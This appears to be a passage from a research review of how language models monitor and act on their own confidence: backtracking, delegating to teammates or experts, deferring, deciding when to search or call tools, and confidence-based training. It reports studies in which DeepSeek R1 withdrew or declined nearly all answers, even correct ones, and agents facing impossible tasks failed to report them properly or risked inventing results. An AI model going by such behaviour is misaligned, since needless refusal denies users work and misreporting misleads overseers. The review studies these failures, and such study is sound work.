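Theron measured stated confidence in models with at most 15 billion parameters. Left alone after the error, the models recovered in 3% to 21% of cases. The results show that if the models had an internal signal of the error, it rarely affected their stated confidence or led to a repair. They don't rule out such a signal, because small models often state high confidence whatever their activations contain.

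### What triggers backtracking?

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering and often backtrack, using words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models have learned to act on the same signal that Gemma stores after an answer. This is a hypothesis, but two later studies found activation directions that influence backtracking and are also related to confidence.

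Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. Whenever a model proposed an answer, they stopped it and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference in activations between high and low ratings as a confidence direction. The probability that the next word would signal backtracking fell by 0.22 to 0.34 when they steered the model towards high confidence at the end of a proposed answer, and rose by 0.36 to 0.42 when they steered it towards low confidence.

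They built another direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did, but had far less effect on stated confidence. This suggests that the confidence direction does more than control whether the model writes words like "Wait".

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, reached a similar result in Qwen3-8B without using confidence ratings to find the direction. They wrote conversations in which a model has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash. They found the direction by comparing activations before and after the dash in the first paragraph the model wrote after working out the rule. On competition maths problems, Qwen's activations moved sharply towards the "before" end of this direction just before Qwen backtracked. Pushing the activations that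 way made Qwen backtrack in more of its solutions, and pushing them the other way made it backtrack in fewer.

Both directions clearly can affect backtracking, but whether they normally do is less certain, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Without steering, activations along their direction correlated with whether the model settled on an answer at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.49 for Olmo, but at zero for the third model. Models also sometimes stopped while still unsure and wrote about how long they had already spent. The movement that Jiang and colleagues observed could be a response to doubts that Qwen had just written, much as Llama's restarts were a response to its off-topic text.

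Most backtracking doesn't correct anything, either. In 84–89% of solutions, the models that Cheng and colleagues studied proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping. They were mostly rechecking an answer they ended up keeping.

A model can change its answer without writing down any doubts. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that carry out their intermediate steps in activations instead of text. In 32% of multiple-choice questions, one answer led for at least three steps before another overtook it and was still ahead at the end. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The final answer was correct in 52% of the reversals. These models can evidently abandon a superficially attractive answer,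 but they may not need a signal that evaluates that answer, because further processing of the question could produce the same reversals, as in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional account.

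## Do models act on knowledge of their own limits when choosing what to do?

A model only has to judge its own answer to decline a quiz question sensibly. When it can pass the question to a colleague, pay for advice or abandon a task, it also has to compare its chance of success with something else, such as the colleague's accuracy or the price of the advice.

### Handing questions to a teammate

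In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question itself or hands it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman ran the game on 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, using hard science problems and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered that question correctly before was at most 0.3, after controlling for the questions' surface features. Few models showed this correlation on all four sets of questions, though newer models generally did better.

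A model with a mediocre confidence signal couldn't do much better than a correlation of 0.3, even though that sounds like very little self-knowledge. In these models, token-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, its confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width with an AUROC of 0.70, and it delegates the half of the questions it is least confident about. It will delegate 64% of the questions it would get wrong and 36% of those it would get right, which is a correlation of 0.29 between delegating and being wrong.

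The correlation between the decision and the entropy of the answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This measure doesn't depend on how good the signal is. Its maximum is about 0.8 if entropy follows a bell curve, because a two-way decision can't reflect every gradation of a continuous signal. Even the best model therefore seems to have left a good part of its signal unused.

A habit of answering rather than delegating explains some of this. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two question sets in two formats and found a significant bias towards answering in every case but one. GPT-5, run without written reasoning, had the strongest bias.

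The models also relied on poor cues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *higher* accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were more accurate than average on those questions. A model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, combined with the other surface features, often predicted delegation at least as well as its own accuracy or entropy did. These models seem to have based delegation partly on how hard they judged a question to be for people in general.

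A model's choices help in practice only if they make the team more accurate than its better member would be alone. If the model gets 50% right and the teammate 60%, the team can score 60% by having the teammate answer everything. Most teams scored well below this standard, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's beat it, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

In the Second Chance Game, where a model has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it can't see, the best models achieved about half of the possible increase in changed answers. Ackerman checked whether they could have done this by guessing, by picking implausible options or by adding noise to their choices. Guessing didn't explain the result, because the new answers were right more often than chance. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed a pattern that none of these strategies could explain on both sets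 of multiple-choice questions. When they changed an answer, they tended to choose the option they had previously ranked second.

However, all the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. Someone who could predict their own answer would find it easiest to avoid when they were sure of it. It looks more like the models became slightly less likely to choose whichever option was leading, which would change the answer mainly when two options were close.

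### Choosing beforehand and judging afterwards

Cacioli's Monitoring Battery covers a wider range of tasks and newer models. Its 524 items test learning, calibration, social reasoning, attention, executive function and help-seeking, and 20 models took all of them. In the first five tasks, the model keeps or withdraws each answer and chooses whether to bet on it. In the help-seeking task, it can ask for a hint or decline.

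Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers whether they were right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers distinctly more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers even on tasks where every one was right. (The remaining six models fell between these groups.)

| Model | Rank for accuracy (of 19) | Withdraw delta, in points | Answered directly in the help-seeking task | Score in the help-seeking task |
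|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39.4 | 98.6% | 0.910 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 31.6 | 84.7% | 0.803 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 27.9 | 98.6% | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1.0 | at least 97% | 0.910 |

Accuracy and sensitivity to errors were nearly unrelated across models. Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta. The paper describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but that would require a strongly negative correlation. GLM-5 and Haiku fit the description, since GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for sensitivity, while Haiku ranked thirteenth and second. GPT-5.4 nano, however, was near the bottom of both rankings.

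The delta is also fragile for accurate models because they make so few errors. Sonnet's delta on the executive function task was 93 points, but it got 97.7% of the 88 items right, so it made only two errors. It would score 93 points by withdrawing both errors and six of its 86 right answers. Its average delta would fall from 39 points to 26 without this task, if the other four were weighted equally.

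Cacioli also argues that judging an answer afterwards and regulating choices beforehand are separate abilities. Part of the evidence is a correlation of only 0.17 between the withdraw delta and the share of help-seeking questions a model answered directly. With 20 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is quite possible. Cacioli acknowledges this and relies more on individual cases, such as Sonnet, which detected many of its errors afterwards but almost never asked for a hint.

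Sonnet may have been right not to ask for hints. A hint halves the credit, so a model with more than a 50% chance of answering correctly can't raise its expected score by requesting one. At least some of the questions were easy, such as a sample question asking for the chemical formula of water. Sonnet answered 98.6% of the questions directly and earned 91% of the available credit, while Haiku, which asked for hints on 13.9%, earned 80%. Haiku may have known less, so the comparison doesn't prove that its hints were wasted, but the share of direct answers is a poor measure of how well a model regulates its choices. DeepSeek R1 failed much more clearly. It declined 98.6% of the questions and scored 0.253, barely above the 0.25 it would have scored by declining them all.

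### Is control the bottleneck?

The best-known claim that models know their limits but fail to act on them comes from *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* relies on it. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight domains, such as arithmetic and social reasoning, and labelled a domain weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on tasks with two components from different domains, and could attempt each component alone, use a tool or defer. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain components that a model attempted alone and got wrong.

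There were four conditions. The last two columns below are averages over 11 of the models and include all components, not only those in weak domains.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Components deferred or sent to a tool | Components the model itself got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 10.2% | 32.4% |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 15.3% | 31.0% |
| Model sees its scores and is told to use them | 0.514 | 23.5% | 28.8% |
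| Outside software enforces deferral | 0.143 | 54.3% | 21.0% |

Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, since showing models their scores achieved nothing and enforcing deferral cut failures by 76%.

The 76% reduction is probably too high. The two versions of the test that included enforcement each showed a reduction of about 60%, while the 0.600 baseline appears to include a third version that had no enforced condition. The baseline rates listed for the individual models also average 0.655, not 0.600. Another 28% of the component records were missing because calls to the models failed, and counting those as errors lowers the reduction to about 56%. Enforcement had a large effect in every analysis, but the exact size is uncertain.

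The effect is large partly because a deferral never counts as a failure. Software that deferred every component would have a confident failure rate of zero. The table shows the trade-off more clearly. Enforcement reduced the number of components that models got wrong from 57 to 25 in every hundred, but it also reduced the number they got right from 32 to 21. Their accuracy on the components they attempted rose from 36% to 46%.

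Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on who handles the deferred components. Wang initially assumes perfect help, then repeats the analysis with help that is right half the time. In the second analysis, models that attempted everything succeeded on 37% of components, and enforced deferral raised this to 47%. But sending everything to the same helper would have scored 50%, if the helper did equally well on the components the models kept. The models got only about 45% of those right, so any helper more accurate than that should have handled them too. The test therefore mostly rewards deferring and is a weak measure of how well models choose what to defer. Wang also reports that 38.7% of deferrals were needless, because the model would have succeeded. Random deferral would produce about the same rate if models succeed on 37% of all components.

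The software also relied on accuracy scores that Wang had measured beforehand, not on the models' self-monitoring signals, so its success can't show that the models knew their limits and failed to act on them. The evidence that they knew their limits is weak too. The MIRROR gap, which Wang treats as a sign of partial self-knowledge, is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. It doesn't measure whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Treated as probabilities, the models' bets had an average Brier score of 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always stating 50%. This looks more like poor monitoring than good monitoring that goes unused, although bets aren't quite probabilities.

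The models did respond to explicit instructions. Failures fell from 0.605 to 0.514 when the prompt both showed the models their scores and told them to act on those scores. A low score alone doesn't indicate whether deferring is desirable, so showing scores without instructions may have failed as much because the request was unclear as because the models couldn't use the information.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* gives better support for a gap between knowing and acting, because its harness acts on the model's own judgments. The harness improved a fixed model's performance on science, code and multimodal tasks, although retrying and combining attempts also uses more computation. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) analysed an agent that can transfer a task to a stronger model partway through, and derived a bound on its excess cost that depends on how well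 calibrated its estimate of success is. On this account, the main problem is instead confident errors, and improving calibration matters more than finding a cleverer rule for acting on the estimate.

### When help costs more than it can earn

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, found a way to test control that doesn't depend on self-knowledge. A model can answer a multiple-choice question itself or consult an expert. A right answer earns one point from either source, and consulting has a price. If *z* is the model's confidence, *a* the expert's accuracy and *c* the total price, asking is worthwhile when

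*z* < *a* − *c*.

With *z* = 0.70, *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.10, the model should ask, because asking the expert earns 0.85 points on average. If asking deducted 1.5 points instead, the model should never ask, however unsure it is, because even a right answer from the expert would leave it with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own would score zero.

Seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, were tested without written reasoning on 2,291 questions at 54 combinations of expert accuracy and price. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, they still asked the expert on 21% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. Confidence nevertheless influenced their choices, and all seven asked more often when less confident. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38–98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0–52% of the tenth they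 were most confident about.

The value of the help barely influenced the models. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, asking should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points under the rule above. The actual changes ranged from −4.3 to 5.6 points. Adding a small penalty for waiting *increased* asking by 12 to 14 points in four models.

Arithmetic is part of the problem. In a separate task with no knowledge questions, the models nearly always identified the larger of two numbers, but when given accuracies and prices, they picked the better action only 59–69% of the time. Always picking the same action would score 50%. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, the models picked the better action 83–99.7% of the time. But in the quiz, supplying the expert's expected score didn't stop models from asking more when a cost first appeared. Models also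 responded to irrelevant wording. With no points at stake, adding that the expert would reply after zero seconds made five of the seven models ask more often, by 0.7 to 23 percentage points.

The researchers chose models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80%-accurate expert was free, which excludes any that never ask. They also gave a simpler version of the test to 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. The failure was common among these models but not universal. At the price that guarantees a loss, 28 of the 46 asked on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 asked on clearly more than half.

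Eight small and medium models could answer questions themselves or consult Qwen3-32B. An outside rule that chose between the two models' stored answers by comparing expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's overall accuracy, and ignored its confidence on the particular question, gained just as much. As in *MIRROR*, the improvement shows that software can handle payoffs better than the models do, and self-monitoring contributed nothing measurable to it.

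### How this fits with confidence-guided abstention

These results are consistent with the four-phase abstention study. In that study, confidence also influenced whether a model declined to answer, but a general reluctance to answer kept GPT-4o far from the threshold in its instructions.

The format of the abstention test also makes it easier for confidence to have the right effect. The option to decline is listed with four answers, so the model can choose it simply because no answer has much probability. A model deciding whether to consult an expert has to weigh its confidence against the expert's accuracy and price, so the same level of confidence can justify either choice.

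Weak signals can explain why models' choices track their errors so loosely, as in the Delegate Game, but not why a model would keep answering when its teammate is always right, or take advice that is certain to lower its score. Avoiding those mistakes takes no self-knowledge. Learned habits are a likelier cause. Training may teach one model to answer whenever it can and another to consult an expert whenever a prompt mentions one, whatever the scoring rule. Kumaran suggests that current training may also reward models for using confidence-like signals to regulate their style and caution, which would help explain why stated confidence predicts a model's decisions better than its accuracy. None of these experiments examined training directly, so this remains a hypothesis.

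### Agents and longer tasks

Reasoning models can express doubt in words before they choose what to do. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested whether such doubt changes the choice. They gave a model a question and a tool, stopped its reasoning just before it finished, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called the tool.

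Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median difference in tool use between the two sentences was 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was 53 to 70 points. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, 2 points more than if the changes had fallen at random. The inserted sentence contained no information about the question, so a discerning model would have followed it on problems it couldn't solve and overruled it on the others. The models mostly just followed it, or didn't. (The researchers judged what a model could do from a single attempt, which will have mislabelled some questions.)

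Planning a queue of work requires more self-knowledge, because a model must predict how much work each solution will take as well as whether it can solve the problem. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) gave 20 models sets of problems with point values and a limited token budget, and asked them to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each. It scored the plans by replaying the models' own earlier solutions, so a plan could fail only through poor choices. Scores fell substantially when models were held to their own token allowances. Budgeting errors persisted even in sets made up entirely of problems the model had already solved, so they don't come only from misjudging which problems it can solve.

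Two tests from October 2026 compare what agents recognise with what they do. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which has 156 scenarios about when to check with the user, every model chose to ask less often when acting than when judging a proposed action. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 computer tasks that could not be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had existed. The model identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but responded correctly in only 26.

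The knowledge here is about the task more than the model's own limits, since nobody could recover the missing records. The 44-point gap also overstates how often the agent noticed the obstacle and continued anyway. To count as correct, the agent had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task itself and give the right reason, so some of the 28 other cases may be mistakes in following the reporting procedure.

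Chen and colleagues then searched automatically for changes to the harness that would improve GPT-5.5's behavior without changing its weights. Rewarding only correct abandonment raised the success rate on the impossible terminal tasks used in the search from 45% to 94%. In a second setting, retail customer service, they tested the selected harness on new tasks. GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 8 of 32 impossible tasks, no more than before the search, and completed only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. With a harness selected for both abandoning impossible tasks and completing feasible ones, it completed 19 of the feasible tasks and abandoned none of them. It responded correctly to 10 of the impossible tasks, but each task was run only once, so the difference is too small to rely on.

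## Can a model use its uncertainty to decide how long to think or when to search?

Further reasoning or a search can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but both take time and money. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews research on human thinking that weighs this kind of benefit against the cost. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the computation's cost. That improvement depends on how likely the current answer is to be right, so a confidence signal should help. Outside software or the model can act on that signal.

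### Software that filters and stops reasoning

Models do better on hard maths problems if they solve each one many times and the most common answer wins. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, reduce the expense by abandoning unpromising solutions early. Their method, DeepConf, scores the model's confidence at each token from the *k* most probable candidates:

*C* = −(1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> log *P*(*j*)

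This looks backwards, but the score is high when the model is sure. With *k* = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.1, because the two tiny probabilities have large negative logarithms. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.1. The method then works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions. For each one, the software averages *C* over every window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. An average over the whole solution could hide the place where the reasoning broke down.
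2. The software sets a cutoff that only the most confident tenth of the 16 solutions would pass. (A gentler version lets nine-tenths pass.)
3. The model writes more solutions, and the software stops each one as soon as a window falls below the cutoff.
4. The remaining solutions vote, weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weight, or after 512 solutions.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, scored 91.8% with single solutions on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. It scored 97.1% with an ordinary vote among 512 solutions and 97.9% with DeepConf, which used 84.7% fewer tokens than the vote. The gain over ordinary voting is only a quarter of one problem, so the token saving matters more. Across three models and four competitions, the strict version of DeepConf used 44% to 85% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +7.8 points.

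Some of that saving comes from stopping early rather than from using confidence. The ordinary vote always uses 512 solutions, even when the first twenty agree, so stopping at 95% agreement would save tokens with unweighted votes too. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) starts from one greedy solution and branches off at selected points, which matched ordinary voting with 7–30% fewer tokens.

Filtering can also lower accuracy when a model is confident and wrong. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on another competition fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. *ThinkRouter* (2026) found that when models reasoned in activations instead of text, their token probabilities late in the reasoning were higher on wrong solutions than on right ones.

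A probe can shorten a single solution. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split models' reasoning wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt, so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label these answers right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict the label from the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an expected calibration error of 0.03 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

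The software then ended the reasoning at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a cutoff. When the model finished on its own, it got 88.6% of the problems right. With a cutoff of 0.85, it got 88.2% right and used 24% fewer tokens. With a cutoff of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while the probe reached 87.4% with the same number of tokens. The researchers compared these cutoffs on the test problems, so a cutoff chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

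Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but fail to use this information. Their experiment shows that the activations often contain enough information to decide when to stop, but the model continues anyway. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model has judged its answer and is disregarding that judgment. Training may also have given the model no reason to stop, since it learned by imitating R1's solutions and could be reproducing the rechecking in them.

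The probe may also rely on maths-specific signs that a solution is finished. Probes trained on maths problems had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles, though a probe trained on the puzzles themselves reached only 0.67.

### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units, a search costs 1, and searching always produces the right answer. If *p* is the model's chance of being right unaided, answering directly costs 10(1 − *p*) on average. Searching pays when

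10(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* < 0.90.

Now suppose the model is overconfident by 15 points. It skips the search whenever it states 90% or more, so it starts skipping at *p* = 0.75. On a question with *p* = 0.80, it states 95% and answers directly, for an expected loss of 2 units instead of 1. Between *p* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.90, overconfidence adds up to 1.5 units of expected loss per question, and half that on average if questions are spread evenly over the range.

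Software designed to account for the bias could undo most of its harm by searching whenever the model states less than 100%. It still couldn't distinguish *p* = 0.86 from *p* = 0.99, because the model would state 100% for both.

Underconfidence does less harm here. If a model is underconfident by 15 points, its stated confidence never exceeds 85%, so it always searches, which wastes at most 1 unit per question.

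Real searches can fail. If searching leads to the right answer with probability *q*, it is worthwhile when *p* < *q* − 0.10, the same form as You and colleagues' rule for consulting an expert. A model can therefore need help that a search won't provide. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separately evaluates whether each tool call is necessary, whether it helps and whether its benefit justifies the resources it uses.

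### Software that decides when to use a tool

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, built MeCo, a trigger for tool use based on a model's activations. They started with questions and explanations of why each one did or didn't require a tool. The model processed each explanation twice, once instructed to act as an assistant that is aware of its limits and once as an assistant that often isn't. They used the main direction in which the activations differed between the two runs as the probe.

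For each question, the model first answers Yes or No to whether it needs a tool. The software then scores the activations at that word by how far they lie along the probe's direction. It keeps a Yes if the score is above one cutoff and a No if the score is below another, and otherwise reverses the answer. Both cutoffs are fitted on example questions.

On a standard set of tool questions, MeCo raised the share of correct decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 68.8% to 79.6% for Llama 3 70B. A simpler method, which applies a fitted cutoff to the probability of "Yes" without a probe, reached 62.7% and 73.7%. When the decision was whether to retrieve documents, the simpler method did almost as well as MeCo for Llama 3 8B (75% versus 76%). Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 4,000 examples helped more than MeCo, raising its accuracy on the tool questions to 80.8%. Adding MeCo to the fine-tuned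 model gained only 1.5 points more.

Accuracy counts needless and missed calls equally, although a missed call is usually much worse. In a comparison of prompts, Llama 3 8B's own answers missed 43% of the necessary calls, and 18% of its calls were needless. Mistral 7B missed only 11%, but 32% of its calls were needless.

MeCo's results are weak evidence of self-monitoring because the correct decision depended on the question, not the model. The questions that required retrieval came from recent news, while the others concerned facts such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, so anyone could sort them by reading them. Li and colleagues also measured only the decisions and acknowledge that they didn't test whether the final answers improved.

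Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used a better definition, under which a task required a tool if the particular model failed it without one. In six Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted this with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, before the model had written anything. Based on this prediction, software began the model's reply with a statement that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model continued from there. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

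Prompts reduced tool use much less selectively. When the prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B made fewer calls on easy and hard tasks alike. Accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard ones for each call avoided per task. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model described calls without making them.

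The probe could be using public information, since the hard tasks included arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented people and events. That would weaken the claim that the models "already know" when they need tools, though it wouldn't change the savings.

### Models that choose for themselves

In these methods, as in *MIRROR*'s enforced deferral, outside software makes or prompts the decision. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured what small models do on their own. It counted a question as requiring a tool if the model failed it at least once in ten attempts without one. The study then gave the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

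| Model | Arithmetic: called when needed | Arithmetic: called when not needed | TruthfulQA: called when needed | TruthfulQA: called when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

Apart from Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the models missed more than half of the tool calls they needed. Llama 3.2 3B was more likely to use the calculator when it didn't need it than when it did. In seven of the eight cases, a model that never called a tool would have made fewer total mistakes, though all of them would have been missed calls.

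Cheng and colleagues conclude that most mistakes arise between recognising the need for a tool and acting on it, because probes could often detect the need from the model's activations. They treat the probe's output as the model's belief, so when the probe is right and the model still acts wrongly, they attribute the mistake to the action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) avoids this by asking a model which tools a task requires, then letting it work freely, and scoring tool overuse and underuse in both settings.

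Training can teach a model to make better choices. For reasoning length, Oh and Gobet describe a 2024 method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a piece of reasoning by

log *P*(right answer with reasoning) − log *P*(right answer without reasoning) − γ × tokens.

If reasoning raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is log 3, or 1.10. With γ = 0.001, the reasoning is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 1,100 tokens. An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 justifies only 54 tokens. Models trained this way reasoned more briefly on easier problems.

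Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that simple rewards can make a model search too much or too little. When they rewarded only right answers, the model was searching on nearly every question by step 50 of training. Adding a fixed penalty for each search made the model search much less, but it also hurt accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250.

Their own method compares the model's attempts with and without search on each training question. If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search reduces the reward. If none succeeds without search but some succeed with it, only searches beyond the fewest used in a successful attempt reduce the reward. Unclear cases carry no penalty. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after an initial stage in which the model learns to search. The researchers repeat the comparison throughout training because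 the model keeps changing. In one run, the share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Across seven sets of questions, a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained with SAAS got 48.7% right with 0.97 searches per question. HiPRAG, the most accurate of the other methods, got 49.8% right with 2.19 searches per question. The SAAS model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with 52.5% to 100% for the other methods.

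The model probably also missed some searches it needed. On the Natural Questions dataset, it got 47.8% right, compared with HiPRAG's 56.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues tried treating a question as answerable without search if the model had answered it correctly just once without searching. Searches fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.05 per question, but accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.1%. *AutoSearch* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Removing its reward for search quality left excessive searching below 1% on every set of questions, but answers scored up to 3.6 points lower than when its reward for efficiency was removed instead.

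A model trained with SAAS acts on its limits without outside software, but it may rely on the question's topic rather than a confidence signal. SAAS bases its reward on correct answers and search counts, whereas some other methods update a model's weights from its own confidence.

Training a model doesn't guarantee that it will take the cost of searching into account. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a model without written reasoning searched almost every time, whatever the cost. Written reasoning reduced needless searches, but the model still adapted only weakly to the cost. Even after reinforcement learning, models made poorly calibrated choices unless they had explicit estimates to work from. Stronger models may choose better than those tested by Sun and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues, which were all Qwen or Llama models with at most 70 billion parameters.

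### Does good retrieval make accurate uncertainty unnecessary?

Yona and colleagues argue that access to search makes it more important for a model to know what it doesn't know. With tools, the model no longer has to contain every fact, but it has to judge when its own knowledge is enough and what to believe when a retrieved page contradicts it. Both of these control decisions depend on its uncertainty. Current benchmarks can hide poor judgment, since a low error rate may reflect good retrieval.

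The earlier example of search penalties gives considerable support to the opposing view. If searching always works, a model that searches every time loses 1 unit per question, and perfect self-knowledge can avoid at most that loss. The possible benefit shrinks as the penalty for searching gets smaller. HiPRAG searched on all the questions it could have answered without searching, but was still the most accurate method in the comparison using Qwen 2.5 7B.

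A model's uncertainty matters more when retrieval is unreliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model is 95% confident in one, and a page that is right 80% of the time gives the other. If the page's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the model is right at 83%, so it should keep its answer. But if the model is overconfident by 15 points, and its answer really has an 80% chance of being right before it reads the page, the two answers are equally likely. With a page that is right 99% of the time, the model should switch in both cases, so its overconfidence doesn't affect the choice.

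Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Kimi K2, with and without a search tool. Half of the questions had no definite answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%.

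For o4-mini, accuracy levelled off at a limit of about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse as the limit rose. So letting a model search more doesn't make it better at deciding when to abstain. However, a model could judge whether a question has an answer without knowing its own limits. Better retrieval can also help, because Xie and colleagues found that models abstained more often when the retrieved text indicated that the question had no answer.

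## Can a model learn from its own confidence?

Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key. The model attempts each problem several times, software scores the attempts, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely. Tang and colleagues, for example, needed correct answers to decide which searches to penalise. Some researchers have replaced the answer key with the model's own confidence, which would allow training on problems that nobody has solved. Others use the answer key to teach the model to state its confidence accurately.

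### Rewarding a model for being certain

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, score each attempt by its self-certainty. For an attempt of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/*nV*) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> log(*V* × *p*<sub>ij</sub>),

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of vocabulary token *j* at step *i*. The score is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few. It is DeepConf's score taken over the whole vocabulary, minus a constant. If four attempts at a problem score 12, 14, 14 and 16, training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. The use is external, because the training software reads the confidence and acts on it.

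The table shows the percentage of right answers from Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 competition maths problems.

| Reward | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

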